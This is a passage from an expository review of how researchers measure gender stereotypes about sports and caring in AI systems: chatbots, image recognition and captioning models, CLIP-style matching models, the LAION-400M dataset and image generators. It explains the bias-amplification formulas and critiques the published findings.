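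The chatbot results partly support the objection. Sports are associated more with men than with women in news text, yet GPT-3.5 described girls playing football and basketball. Small changes in an item can reverse the answer. GPT-4o mostly made the child a girl when the item mentioned practising football with a cousin, but always a boy when it mentioned loving football in PE lessons. Fulgu and Capraro cite a similar effect from Busker and colleagues, who found negative gender stereotypes in 27.3% of ChatGPT's answers when they asked it to complete statements such as "women are so...", and in 57.4% when they asked "Why are women so...?" A benchmark result from one of these forms would therefore not apply to the other.

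Kozlowski and colleagues showed that embedding scores predict what people believe about sports. The scores also fit the behaviour of at least one early model, GPT-3, which wrote more about family for women and more about sports for men. The gender differences across its topics correlated at 0.84 with those in the novels, so patterns in human writing can carry over into what a model writes.

These findings are compatible if later training makes a chatbot's gender associations differ from those in its corpus. If so, corpus scores should predict a chatbot's answers better for caring than for male-coded sports, because the female-coded answers in Fulgu and Capraro's test stayed close to the stereotype. This is a guess, since the test had only two pairs of sentences about caring. Researchers could check it directly by calculating gender scores for a few dozen sports and care tasks in a corpus,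 asking a current chatbot for several hundred stories about each, and seeing whether the scores predict how often the main character is a woman.

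## Checking whether recognition and captioning models enlarge the skew

An auditor checks whether a model enlarges the gender skew in its training data by subtracting the skew in the training labels from the skew in the model's predictions for new images. The naming model that Harrison and colleagues tested showed no sign of enlarging the skew, but several earlier models that recognised activities, detected objects or wrote captions did.

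### Cooking: from 66% to 84% women

The method comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which is by a different team from Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, who labelled people in COCO. The 2017 paper gives each activity or object a bias score towards women, which equals the female share, and a score towards men, which equals 1 minus the female share.

In the training images of imSitu, the collection organised by verbs, cooking had a score of 0.66 towards women, meaning that about 66% of the people cooking were women. In a model's predictions for new images, the score was 0.84, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The abstract reports the same result as 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares (roughly 66% minus 33% in training, and 84% minus 16% in the predictions). This is the best-known example of bias amplification, but it concerns cooking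 and provides no evidence about caring.

To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues averaged the differences:

mean amplification = sum of (score in predictions − score in training) / number of activities

For each activity, the sum uses the score of the gender that appears in more than half of the training images. The auditor needs no gender labels for the new images because the method assumes that those images have the same mix of men and women as the training images. If the new images really did show more women cooking, the formula would count the difference as amplification.

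The models they tested score combinations of labels together. Such a model can use the label "cooking" to make "spatula" more likely when the spatula is hard to see, and it can make "woman" more likely in the same way. The results on images held back from training were:

| | imSitu (212 verbs) | COCO (66 objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with more men than women | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Share that the model amplified | 45.8% | 65.7% |
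| Mean amplification | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Mean amplification where one gender had over 70% | 7.2 points | 8.1 points |

The male-skewed items closest to sports were coaching in imSitu, and tennis rackets and snowboards in COCO. The paper's discussion gives no amplification figures for them, and it covers no verb that clearly refers to caring for someone.

The model amplified the gender skew of fewer than half of the verbs in imSitu, so much of the average amplification came from large changes in a minority of verbs. For example, the female share for "serving" rose from 60% to 88%, and the male share for "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

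### Predicting gender from a snowboard

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several flaws in this formula, including that it tracks only the gender with more than half of the images. Suppose 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in a collection play football, and a model always gets gender right. If the model misses all ten female players, men's share of the predicted players rises from 80% to 100%, an amplification of 20 points. If it instead wrongly labels the ten other men as players, it makes just as many mistakes that favour the stereotype, but men's share rises only to 83%, an amplification of 3 points.

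The formula also uses 50% as its baseline, although men appear in 71% of the COCO images in the analysis. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so by the formula ovens are skewed towards men, but relative to the whole collection they are skewed towards women. The model's predictions lowered the men's share to 46%. This increased the skew towards women, but it counts as a 10-point reduction in bias under the formula.

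A third problem is that the formula cannot tell whether the model predicted gender from the activity or the activity from gender. Wang and Russakovsky therefore measured the two separately. For men and snowboards, the calculations are:

gender from activity = P(predicts man | snowboard) − P(man | snowboard)

activity from gender = P(predicts snowboard | man) − P(snowboard | man)

P(man | snowboard) is the proportion of snowboard images that show a man. The calculation for women is the same, except that the sign is reversed if women appear with snowboards less often than their share of the whole collection would suggest. A positive number therefore always means a stronger association than in the data. The final score is the average of the results for the two genders.

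In an invented collection of 700 images of men and 300 of women, 72 men and 8 women have snowboards. Model A finds every snowboard but labels 4 of the 8 women with snowboards as men. Model B labels everyone's gender correctly but misses the snowboards of 4 women. Neither model makes any other mistakes.

| | Original formula | Gender from snowboard | Snowboard from gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 0 |
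| Model B | 4.7 points | 0 | 0.7 points |

The original formula gives the two models almost the same score, but a developer would have to fix gender prediction in model A and snowboard detection in model B. The sizes of the two directional scores are not comparable, because each model's four mistakes are measured as a share of a different total, 80 snowboard images for model A and 300 images of women for model B.

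Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on COCO five times and reported both scores for each object. Their list includes all ten of COCO's sports objects. The units, which they do not state, are almost certainly percentage points:

| Object | Gender from object | Object from gender |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball glove | 27.1 ± 4.1 | −0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Skateboard | 11.4 ± 3.5 | −0.28 ± 0.03 |
| Snowboard | 10.1 ± 2.1 | 0.40 ± 0.13 |
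| Tennis racket | 9.2 ± 3.1 | −0.09 ± 0.08 |
| Surfboard | 3.8 ± 4.8 | −0.02 ± 0.05 |
| Sports ball | 3.4 ± 1.6 | −1.44 ± 0.20 |
| Skis | 0.2 ± 2.1 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Frisbee | −1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.09 ± 0.17 |
| Kite | −2.7 ± 3.4 | −0.09 ± 0.04 |
| Baseball bat | −3.7 ± 2.5 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |

When predicting gender from the objects, the model clearly exaggerated the link for five of them and clearly weakened it for the frisbee and the baseball bat. The bat and the baseball glove had opposite results, so a figure for a single object is weak evidence about a sport.

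The tennis racket may be an exception in another way. The full list seems to run from the most female object to the most male, and the racket comes between the oven, at 56% men, and the keyboard, at 70%. If so, tennis rackets lean slightly towards women compared with COCO as a whole, and the model labelled too many tennis players as women. The 2017 paper listed the racket as male-skewed because it used 50% as the baseline.

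The researchers also covered the people in the images and retrained the model. The average score for predicting gender from objects rose from 2.7 to 4.9 points, while the score for predicting objects from gender fell from 0.1 to −0.5. With the people hidden, the model had to rely on the surroundings, which Meister and colleagues found still contain cues to gender.

Predictions can be skewed even when the amplification score is zero. If 90% of the snowboarders in a collection are men, a model that labels every image correctly scores zero but still labels 90% of the snowboarders as men. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that a negative score means only that the model's predictions are less skewed than the data.

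Researchers have since proposed measures for cases that these formulas do not handle. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) proposes measures for combinations of several attributes. *DPA* (2024) proposes one for datasets that are already balanced, where counting how often a gender and an activity appear together shows no initial skew to amplify. Such datasets can also be checked by testing how well a classifier can guess gender from a model's output. This test can also be applied to captions, but it does not separate the two directions. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a caption measure designed to separate them.

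### Captions that turn women into men

A captioning model can write "person" or "snowboarder" instead of "man" or "woman". In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) therefore counted a caption as an error only if it gave the wrong gender. They trained a standard captioning model on COCO images whose human captions identified a man or a woman, with roughly one woman for every three men.

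The model got gender wrong in 12.8% of the test images. On a balanced set of 500 images of women and 500 of men, the error rate was 19.3%. The results by gender on the first test set explain the increase:

| Gender in the caption | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Wrong | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| Neutral | 19.6% | 20.7% |

The average of 34.1% and 4.2% is 19.2%, almost exactly the error rate on the balanced set. The model therefore got women's gender wrong at about the same rate in both sets, but women made up more of the balanced one. The overall error rate on skewed data can be low even when a model describes a third of women as men.

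These mistakes also enlarge the skew in the collection as a whole. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018), the ratio of captions that mention only women to captions that mention only men was 0.466 for the human captions and 0.265 for the model's. Women's share of these captions therefore fell from 32% to 21%.

Burns and colleagues report that the captioning model had some of its lowest gender error rates on sports images. It gave the wrong gender in 2.8% of images with skateboards, 7.2% with baseball and 7.3% with snowboards, compared with 27.7% for kitchens and 30.3% for umbrellas. But "man" is usually right for a skateboarder in COCO. If three out of 100 skateboarders are women, a model that always writes "man" has an error rate of 3% and mislabels every woman. The researchers do not give separate rates for men and women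 within each sport, so the low error rates do not show that the model described female skateboarders correctly.

They also checked which part of the image the model relied on for gender. They blanked out one small square at a time and measured how much the probability of "man" or "woman" dropped. The square with the largest drop was on the person in 42.8% of the images, compared with 21.3% for a randomly chosen point. In one example, the model correctly wrote that a man was holding a tennis racket, but a heat map showed that it had not used the man's appearance to predict his gender.

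*Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* tested more models with a test set called COCO-GB. The paper found that about 90% of COCO's surfboard images showed only male surfers. A test set with the same skew rewards a model for writing "man" whenever it detects a surfboard. COCO-GB therefore uses 500 images of women and 500 of men, selected so that each type of object appears about equally often with women and men.

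The average error rate was 7.7% on the original test set and 12.1% on the balanced one. On the balanced set, the models gave the wrong gender for 16.7% of women and 7.7% of men. The error rate was higher for women in ten of the eleven model versions. One model had an error rate of 5.5% on the original images, among the lowest, but mislabelled 26.8% of the women in the balanced set, the highest rate of any model. The problem did not show up in caption quality scores, because one wrong word makes little difference to how closely a sentence resembles a human caption.

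Training models to achieve higher quality scores raised the error rate for women in three of four cases, by an average of 5.1 points across those three. Models that received extra information from a separate object detector had lower error rates for women, at about 9%.

Both teams took their gender labels from captions, so a model that repeats the annotators' guesses counts as correct. Three people checked 400 labels for the COCO-GB team and confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men.

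### What the attempted corrections revealed

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by adjusting their trained model's predictions, leaving the model itself unchanged. Their program repeatedly changed the scores of gendered labels, aiming to bring men's share for each activity within five points of their share in the training data. On the test images, this reduced mean amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 points for imSitu and from 4.0 to 2.1 for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. The program needs predictions for the whole test set at once, so it would not suit an application that captions one photograph at a time.

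Wang and Russakovsky reduced amplification on COCO further with a simpler change. The original model had predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, although men appeared in 71.2%. They raised the score an image needed to count as showing a man until the two percentages matched, and mean amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. By the original formula, almost all of the amplification in COCO came from predicting "man" too often overall. Predictions for particular activities could still be stereotyped, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

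Training on equal numbers of images of women and men only slightly reduced models' error rates for women. Burns and colleagues repeated images of women until the model saw as many women as men, and its error rate for women fell from 34.1% to 33.8%. The COCO-GB team continued training a model on 4,000 images of women and 4,000 of men. The model's error rate fell from 25.1% to 24.3% for women and rose from 4.4% to 7.4% for men.

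Both teams suggest that how often each gender appears in particular surroundings matters more than the overall numbers of men and women. This is plausible, since repeating a photograph of a woman in a kitchen does not weaken the link between men and snowboards. However, neither experiment tested this explanation directly, because neither balanced the genders within each activity.

Burns and colleagues developed the Equalizer, a correction meant to stop a captioning model from inferring a person's gender from the surroundings. It adds two penalties during training. The first penalises the model for giving "man" and "woman" different probabilities when the person in the image is covered. The second penalises it when the person is visible and the correct gender word isn't much more likely than the wrong one. The model can still write "person" in either case.

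With both penalties, the error rate for women fell from 34.1% to 13.0%, and the rate for men stayed between 4% and 5%. This is good evidence that the original model had been predicting gender from the surroundings. Part of the improvement came from using gender-neutral words more often, which rose from about 20% of captions to 30% for women and 36% for men. The surroundings still had some influence. When the researchers covered the people in the test images, the Equalizer's captions mentioned men twice as often as women.

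The Equalizer helped less with sports. Errors fell from 30.3% to 17.6% for umbrellas, but rose for skateboards (from 2.8% to 3.1%), snowboards (from 7.3% to 8.1%) and baseball (from 7.2% to 11.3%). When almost everyone in a group of images is a man, a model that stops assuming people are men can make more mistakes overall, even if it describes the few women better.

Correcting a captioning model's gender errors can also add stereotyped errors elsewhere in the caption. Wang and Russakovsky found captions in which the Equalizer gave the right gender but added a false, stereotyped detail. Bhargava tried to prevent this by having one model write a caption without gendered words and her classifier for cropped images supply the gender. The predicted gender then could not influence how the first model described the activity.

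### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Multimodal chat models, which accept images as well as text, have largely replaced the captioning models above and make far fewer gender mistakes when a person is clearly visible. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six openly available models by having them describe 1,065 COCO images of women and 1,065 of men. Depending on the model, the error rate for women ranged from 1.7 percentage points above the rate for men to 0.2 points below it. For the captioning model from 2018, the rate for women was 30 points above the rate for men.

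Part of the improvement may come from easier images. Xiang and colleagues kept only photographs of one person whose gender was clear both to annotators and from the captions, whereas the earlier test included people whose gender annotators had guessed. The new results are also averages across all activities, so they could be close to zero even if a model made most of its remaining mistakes on female snowboarders.

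The gap widened slightly when the prompt included examples. With eight captioned images of men in the prompt, the model Phi-3.5 gave the wrong gender for 2.3% of women, compared with 0.8% when the eight images showed women. Developers often select examples that resemble the new image. In COCO, this method picked mostly images of men, and with Phi-3.5 it skewed the results at least as much as using only images of men.

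Other tasks still produce large gaps. The researchers showed the models photographs of people at work and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his stethoscope". MiniCPM, one of the six models, had an error rate 28 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 13 points higher for men. Both had shown almost no gender gap in captioning, so a test of captions alone would have missed these biases.

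The most relevant new evidence about caring comes from Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations, with faces hidden or featureless, and a human reviewer removed any image that revealed gender. When they asked four models to describe what the person was doing, three almost always avoided mentioning gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes specified one, and described the babysitter as male in 37% of images and as female in none.

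The researchers then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. For three occupations that involve looking after others, the shares of "female" answers were:

| | Babysitter | Nurse | Preschool teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the US workforce | 93% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen2-VL | 28% | 67% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28% | 65% | 53% |
| LLaVA | 3% | 42% | 27% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17% | 53% | 47% |

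Amplifying the stereotype of caring as female would produce the opposite result. The models seem to treat men as the default, as CLIP did in the test by Wolfe and Caliskan. They output "male" for every firefighter and chef, and for at least 88% of hairdressers. The stereotype still had some influence, because they output "female" much more often for nurses than for firefighters.

The researchers also compared the numbers the model uses to represent parts of each image with those it uses for male and female words. For several female-dominated occupations, including babysitting, the image parts matched female words more closely in the middle of the network, but the match weakened before the output. The same pattern appeared in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to act as a chat assistant, so that training did not create it.

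Some of the male answers may come from details in the pictures. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the internal association with female words, so the clothes in the babysitter images could have affected the guesses. The team repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but only for nurses and construction workers. The 15 occupations include no athlete or coach. All ten models in the two studies are openly available, so leading commercial chatbots may behave differently.

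*BioPro* (2025) measures how often LLaVA's captions mention gender for 3,410 COCO images in which annotators could not determine a person's gender. Its measure does not distinguish "man" from "woman", but the same images could be used to test for sports stereotypes. An auditor could sort them by activity and count the two words separately, to see whether a current model still writes "man" for a snowboarder in goggles, and what it writes for someone pushing a pram with their back to the camera.

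## Testing models that match images with text

An auditor gives an image-text matching model an image and a set of captions, and the model scores how well each caption fits the image instead of generating text. CLIP and similar models use two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Developers train both encoders on pairs of images and texts until the lists point in similar directions for matching pairs but not for mismatched ones. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which researchers also use to compare word embeddings.

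Auditors test for a stereotype by keeping the activity in the caption fixed and changing only the gender. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, give the example of a photograph of a male nurse. CLIPScore, a metric that uses CLIP to grade captions, gave 0.67 to the correct caption, "a man who is a nurse", and 0.71 to the incorrect but stereotypical one, "a woman who is a nurse".

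A single photograph of a nurse is weak evidence of a stereotype, since the model may misidentify that nurse's gender or may score captions with "woman" higher for any activity. An auditor needs to compare how often the model picks the wrong caption for men and for women across many images of both doing the same thing.

### Two people and one activity

In *GABInsight* (2024), Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues tested 12 models on 37 activities. They made about 5,500 images with the image generator DALL-E 3 because photographs of some combinations of gender and activity are scarce. They determined the expected gender for each activity by having a language model fill in "man" or "woman" as the person doing it, rather than by surveying people. The sports were American football and high diving, expected of men, and Pilates and roller derby, expected of women. The two activities closest to caring,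 holding a baby and tying a child's hair into a ponytail, were both expected of women.

When an image showed only one person, the models chose the right caption about 80% of the time, whether or not that person had the expected gender. The harder images showed a man and a woman, only one of whom was doing the activity, with captions such as "a woman is holding a baby and a man is in the scene" or the same sentence with the genders swapped. For the 12 activities the researchers had collected as stereotypes, including American football, Pilates and tying a child's hair, accuracy was roughly 60% when the person of the expected gender was doing the activity and 47% when the other person was.

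Abdollahi and colleagues report two differences: a fall of 33.2 points when a person of the expected gender joins the scene, and a gap of 13.2 points between the two kinds of two-person image. The gap is the better measure of stereotyping, because both sets of images contain a man and a woman. Most of the fall does not reflect stereotypes, because a model with no stereotype that could not tell who was doing what would guess, and its accuracy would drop from 80% to 50%.

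They do not report this gap for each activity, so it is unclear whether it exists for activities involving football or a child's hair. There are too few images to settle this for a single model. For American football, 34 two-person images show a man playing and 30 show a woman playing, which gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way.

The researchers also reversed the task, giving the models one caption and asking them to choose between two images. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. They conclude that the bias is mainly in the text encoder. For example, suppose the caption about a man playing football scores 0.30 with both images, and the caption about a woman playing scores 0.29 with both. The model will choose the first caption for both images, even the one that shows a woman playing. But when it is given one caption and has to choose an image, the two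 images are tied, so the difference between the captions' scores has no effect.

A test without images supports this explanation. The researchers checked whether the text encoder placed neutral sentences, such as "a person is doing Pilates", closer to the same sentence with "woman" or with "man". For the 12 stereotyped activities, the neutral sentence was closer to the version with the expected gender in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A random list of activities would probably give lower figures, because the researchers chose activities that another language model strongly associated with one gender.

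To choose activities, they sampled 20 million captions from LAION-400M and used software to count male and female subjects for each combination of verb and object. They selected "holding baby" as one of the female combinations, which is direct evidence on caring. They give no counts for it, and someone may hold a baby only for a photograph, but few studies have measured anything this close to caring in web captions.

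### Missing words and personality traits

Another way to separate what a model sees from what it assumes is to change the picture and keep the sentence. Malik and Johansson (2023), in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 50 sentences with a missing word, of which 19 were male-coded, 21 female-coded and 10 neutral. They paired each sentence with a picture of a man, a picture of a woman and a completely black image. The models had to fill in the missing word, so this is not a matching score, but the logic is the same. The table gives the share of male words from FLAVA, the newest of the three models they tested:

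| Image | Male-coded sentences | Female-coded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 84% | 81% |
| Woman | 32% | 19% |
| Black | 84% | 33% |

FLAVA followed the stereotype when the image showed nobody, but mostly followed the image when it showed a person. Its 32% and 19% for women correspond to six of 19 sentences and four of 21, a difference too small to show that the stereotype still mattered. VisualBERT, an older model, chose a male word for 89% of the male-coded sentences whatever the image showed, so it was hardly using the images. Malik and Johansson do not list the male-coded and female-coded activities or report separate results for sports or caring. Their one example is a sentence about a therapist, a job that involves helping people.

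*VLStereoSet* (Zhou, Lai and Jiang, 2022) tested traits instead of activities. Each of its 1,028 images has three captions, such as "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and the meaningless "My sister is hi". The bias score covers only images that contradict a stereotype, such as a picture of a rude sister, and is the percentage of these for which the model still picks the stereotypical caption. For gender, CLIP scored 49%, and the six models tested ranged from 35% to 54%.

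Zhou and colleagues compare these scores with 33%, the expected score from picking among three captions at random. That baseline is too low for a model that can recognise a meaningless caption. CLIP ranked one of the two meaningful captions first for 85% of the gender images, so if it had guessed between those two, it would have scored about 42%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 103 gender images that contradict a stereotype, although the paper's image counts imply 243. With 103 images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so CLIP's 49% could be the result of guessing between the meaningful captions. A fairer comparison would use the error rate on images that fit the stereotype, which the paper does not give.

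The researchers also looked for the source of the bias in CLIP and another model. Replacing "sister" with "sibling" usually made the stereotypical caption less likely, which suggests that the link between the words contributed to the bias. But they tested only images where the model had already chosen the stereotypical caption. Some of those choices were probably close, so almost any change to the caption could have reversed them.

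VLStereoSet covers caring as a trait, but not who looks after a child or plays a sport. *Multimodal Bias* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023) also leaves out activities. It used CLIP to label 1,260 images found by searching for "man" and "woman" in nine regions, and the available labels were all occupations and adjectives. For the Arabic searches, the most common label was "knowledgeable" for men and "modest" for women.

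### When developers use the score as a grade

Developers also use matching scores to compare captioning models and to train them. A score that favours a stereotype can reward a model for a mistake. Qiu and colleagues tested for this bias with 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image came with a correct caption and one that differed only in gender. They called a profession, activity or object biased if CLIPScore, one such score, rated the correct caption higher significantly more often for images of one gender than the other.

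By this definition, 61.5% of the activities were biased. CLIPScore was more accurate for women in images of running, jogging, biking, climbing, skating and exercising, and more accurate for men in images of pitching and fishing, and of people with a basketball. The results for activities such as running are surprising, because a metric that favoured men in sports should have made more mistakes on female runners than on male ones. CLIPScore was more accurate for women in 21 of the 29 activities that the paper lists as biased, so it may have had a general preference for captions with "woman" in this collection.

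None of the activities is childcare. The closest to caring is hugging, for which the metric was more accurate for men. "Nurse" is not among the professions listed as biased, so the mistake with the male nurse is an example from one image and does not show how CLIPScore scores nurses on average. "Athlete" and "footballer" are not on the list either.

The researchers then corrected the wrong gender words in captions from a captioning model. CLIPScore rated the uncorrected version higher in 53.7% of comparisons, and in 55.9% of those involving activities.

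Using CLIPScore as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor highly rated outputs, slightly raised the captioning model's share of captions with the wrong gender, from 6.3% to 6.8% on the researchers' own images. They propose adding CIDEr, a score that measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The combined score showed no gender bias in their test, but the reference captions there always contained the right gender word, so CIDEr was almost certain to favor the correct caption. In practice, the combined score would be only as reliable as the annotators' gender labels.

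### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

None of these tests shows where a model's associations come from. To investigate this, Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, a dataset that developers have used to train openly available versions of CLIP. The dataset consists of web links, some of which no longer worked, so they recovered about 91% of the images. Software drew boxes around the people, and the researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

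The researchers trained their gender classifier on 100,000 cropped images, most of which had received the same label from three other models. The classifier labelled each image "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". Its labels matched human labels for 95% of the people in PHASE and 90% in FACET. After examining the disagreements, the researchers attributed the lower figure to errors in about 10% of FACET's own labels. If they are right, those errors also make FACET's counts of male and female athletes less certain.

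Girrbach and colleagues say that CLIP treats men as the default because of the surplus of men (42% of the boxes, compared with 35% for women). This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also found that only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. A word in a web caption therefore usually accompanies a picture of only one gender, and a model can learn to associate the word with that gender without learning to identify who is doing what. This may be one reason the models in *GABInsight* did so badly when a man and a woman appeared together.

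### Sports themes, but no caring

To find out which subjects go with which people, the researchers had a multimodal model describe each of the 200 million people. They then used software to find recurring patterns in the descriptions and match these to a list of 2,392 topics. They measured the link between a group and a topic with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ]

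Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In an invented collection of 1,000 people, 450 are women and 100 are playing football. If gender and football were unrelated, about 45 of the players would be women. If only 15 are, the PMI for women and football is the natural logarithm of 15/45, or −1.10. For men, it is the logarithm of 85/55, or 0.44. Zero means no association, and a positive score means the pair is more common than expected. The score does not show how common a topic is, so a rare sport can score higher than football.

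The published tables list the 20 highest-scoring topics for each of 14 groups, which combine two genders with seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity. Counting sports together with their equipment, venues and competitions, about 50 of the 140 entries for men concern sport, compared with 13 of the 140 for women. Some examples are:

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball (1.46), American football (1.02) | hoop in rhythmic gymnastics (0.67), rings in artistic gymnastics (0.57) |
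| Latino | soccer (1.19), rugby (0.78) | enduro, a form of motorcycle racing (0.87) |
| South Asian | kabaddi (2.10), cricket (1.90) | kabaddi (2.11) |
| White | ice hockey (0.60), auto racing (0.46) | BMX freestyle (0.73), surfing (0.68) |

Because the groups combine gender and ethnicity, a high score may not reflect gender. Kabaddi, a team contact sport popular in South Asia, has almost the same score for South Asian men and women, so in this dataset it is associated with South Asians in general rather than with women. Surfing is better evidence of a link with women. It does not appear on the list for White men, where the lowest score is 0.37, so it is more strongly associated with White women than with White men. In COCO, by contrast, most surfers are men.

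The gymnastics entries may be a mistake. The software matched patterns to topics by the similarity of their wording, and descriptions of hoop earrings and finger rings could easily match "hoop" and "rings". "Curling", which also appears for Black women, might likewise come from descriptions of hair. The researchers found a similar error in which "java (programming language)" stood for the Indonesian island. They do not mention a problem with gymnastics, but the images need checking before anyone cites it as a female-coded sport in LAION-400M.

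No theme for looking after children, sick people or older people appears in the tables for either gender. The closest entries include "pregnancy and childbirth" (0.71) for White women and "kids & teens" (0.60) for Southeast Asian women. "Geriatric medicine" (0.57) is listed for White men, but it appears beside "senior citizens" and "ageism", so it probably reflects pictures of older men rather than of men caring for older people. Caring could still lean clearly towards women in the dataset without reaching the top 20. The descriptions of individual people are public and the gender labels are available on request, so another team could search for people feeding, bathing or carrying a child and calculate what share of them are female.

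### From the data to the model

The most ambitious part of the audit tests whether gender associations in LAION-400M predict those in models. The researchers used words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", including 2,261 from the list that Guilbeault and colleagues had compiled. For each word, they found the web captions containing it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured the word's association with women in CLIP:

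association = (average cosine with images of women − average cosine with images of men) / standard deviation of the cosines

If a word had average cosines of 0.24 with women and 0.21 with men, and the standard deviation was 0.03, its association would be 1. The researchers plotted each word's association against its share of women and fitted a straight line. R² is the proportion of the variation in the model's associations that the line accounts for.

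| Model and images | R² |
|---|---|
| CLIP, tested with images of faces | 0.57 |
| CLIP, tested with images from PHASE | 0.64 |
| CLIP, tested with images from LAION-400M | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.63 |

The results for 12 versions of CLIP followed the same pattern. The researchers also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce up to 100 usable images per word, and measured the share showing women. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points.

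In their summary, 60–70% of the models' gender bias is predictable from the data. This does not mean the data caused 60–70% of the bias for each word. At an R² of 0.64, the typical distance between a word and the line is 60% of the overall spread, so the prediction for a particular word can be badly wrong. R² also doesn't show whether a model amplifies the skew. If CLIP's associations all doubled, the line would be steeper but fit just as well.

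The words also describe kinds of people, not activities, so a good fit for "sailor" and "client" doesn't show how well the data predict a model's associations with playing football or feeding a baby.

A more basic difficulty is that a dataset can predict a model's associations without having produced them. The Stable Diffusion models learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, yet the skew in LAION-400M predicted their associations about as well as it predicted CLIP's. The researchers expected this because the two collections probably have similar content. Even within one dataset, a model may learn an association indirectly. If captions often mention nurses and scrubs together, and scrubs appear mostly on women, the model could link "nurse" to women partly through the clothing.

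Showing that the training data cause a model to associate an activity with one gender would require changing the data. A developer could train one CLIP model on LAION-400M and another on a copy with equal numbers of men and women in the football images, keeping everything else the same. If the second model associated football less strongly with men, the changed images would be the likely reason. The same experiment with pictures of childcare would test the link between caring and women. Both experiments would require training models from scratch, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do.

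## Testing image generators with prompts that name no gender

To test an image generator for a stereotype, an auditor writes a prompt that names an activity but no gender, generates many images from it, and counts the men and women. A consistent skew must then come from the model or from software that edits the prompt before the model receives it. The most extensive test of both sports and caring is Girrbach and colleagues' 2025 study of everyday situations, which is separate from their audit of LAION-400M.

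### From 3,217 prompts to 2.3 million images

The study uses 1,405 prompts about activities, 737 about places, 500 about objects and 575 about occupations. The researchers wrote five versions of each, starting with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". They tested five openly available generators: Flux, Flux-Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each generator produced 40 images per version, or 200 per prompt, for a total of 3,217,000 images across all five.

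The researchers then processed the images in four steps:

1. A detector found the people in each image and cropped them out.
2. A multimodal model labelled each crop "female", "male" or "unclear".
3. A filter discarded images with no people, images with nobody whose gender was clear, and images with both a man and a woman.
4. If fewer than 100 of a generator's 200 images for a prompt remained, the researchers dropped that prompt for that generator.

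This left 2,293,295 images, or 71%. The researchers calculated the female share for each prompt, averaged the shares within each cluster of similar prompts, and then averaged the five generators. The results for sports and caring were:

| Cluster | Type of prompt | Female share |
|---|---|---|
| Football | activity | 2% |
| Baseball places, such as a batting cage | place | 7% |
| Physical activities, largely yoga | activity | 83% |
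| Childcare places | place | 60% |
| Volunteering | activity | 82% |
| Care jobs | occupation | 86% |
| Baby care | activity | 88% |
| Nursing jobs | occupation | 96% |

Football is among the study's ten most male activity clusters and yoga is among its ten most female, so an average for "sports" would describe neither. No other sport is on either list, so if basketball, tennis or swimming formed their own clusters, their shares must be between about 16% and 76%. The appendix gives details for shops, musical instruments and dental jobs, but not for sports.

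The football figure may reflect watching matches as well as playing, because the prompts come from things American workers said they had recently done. The female share for watching television was only 13%. Baby care is the most direct evidence on caring, since volunteering, for example, can mean planting trees.

### Images with both a man and a woman

The filtering removed 38% of the images for activities but only 6% of those for occupations. The researchers also dropped 17% to 24% of the activity prompts, depending on the generator. The filtering removed about 303,000 images because nobody in them had a clear gender. The other removed images showed no people, showed both a man and a woman, or belonged to a dropped prompt. Girrbach and colleagues do not report how many were in each group.

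This matters for caring because many pictures of family life show a couple. Suppose that of 100 images of baby care, 50 show a woman alone with the baby, seven show a man alone with it and 43 show both parents. The filter discards the 43, so the female share is 50 / 57, or 88%. But men appear in half of the original images, and women make up 65% of the adults. The published 88% could come from a collection like this one or from one with hardly any fathers.

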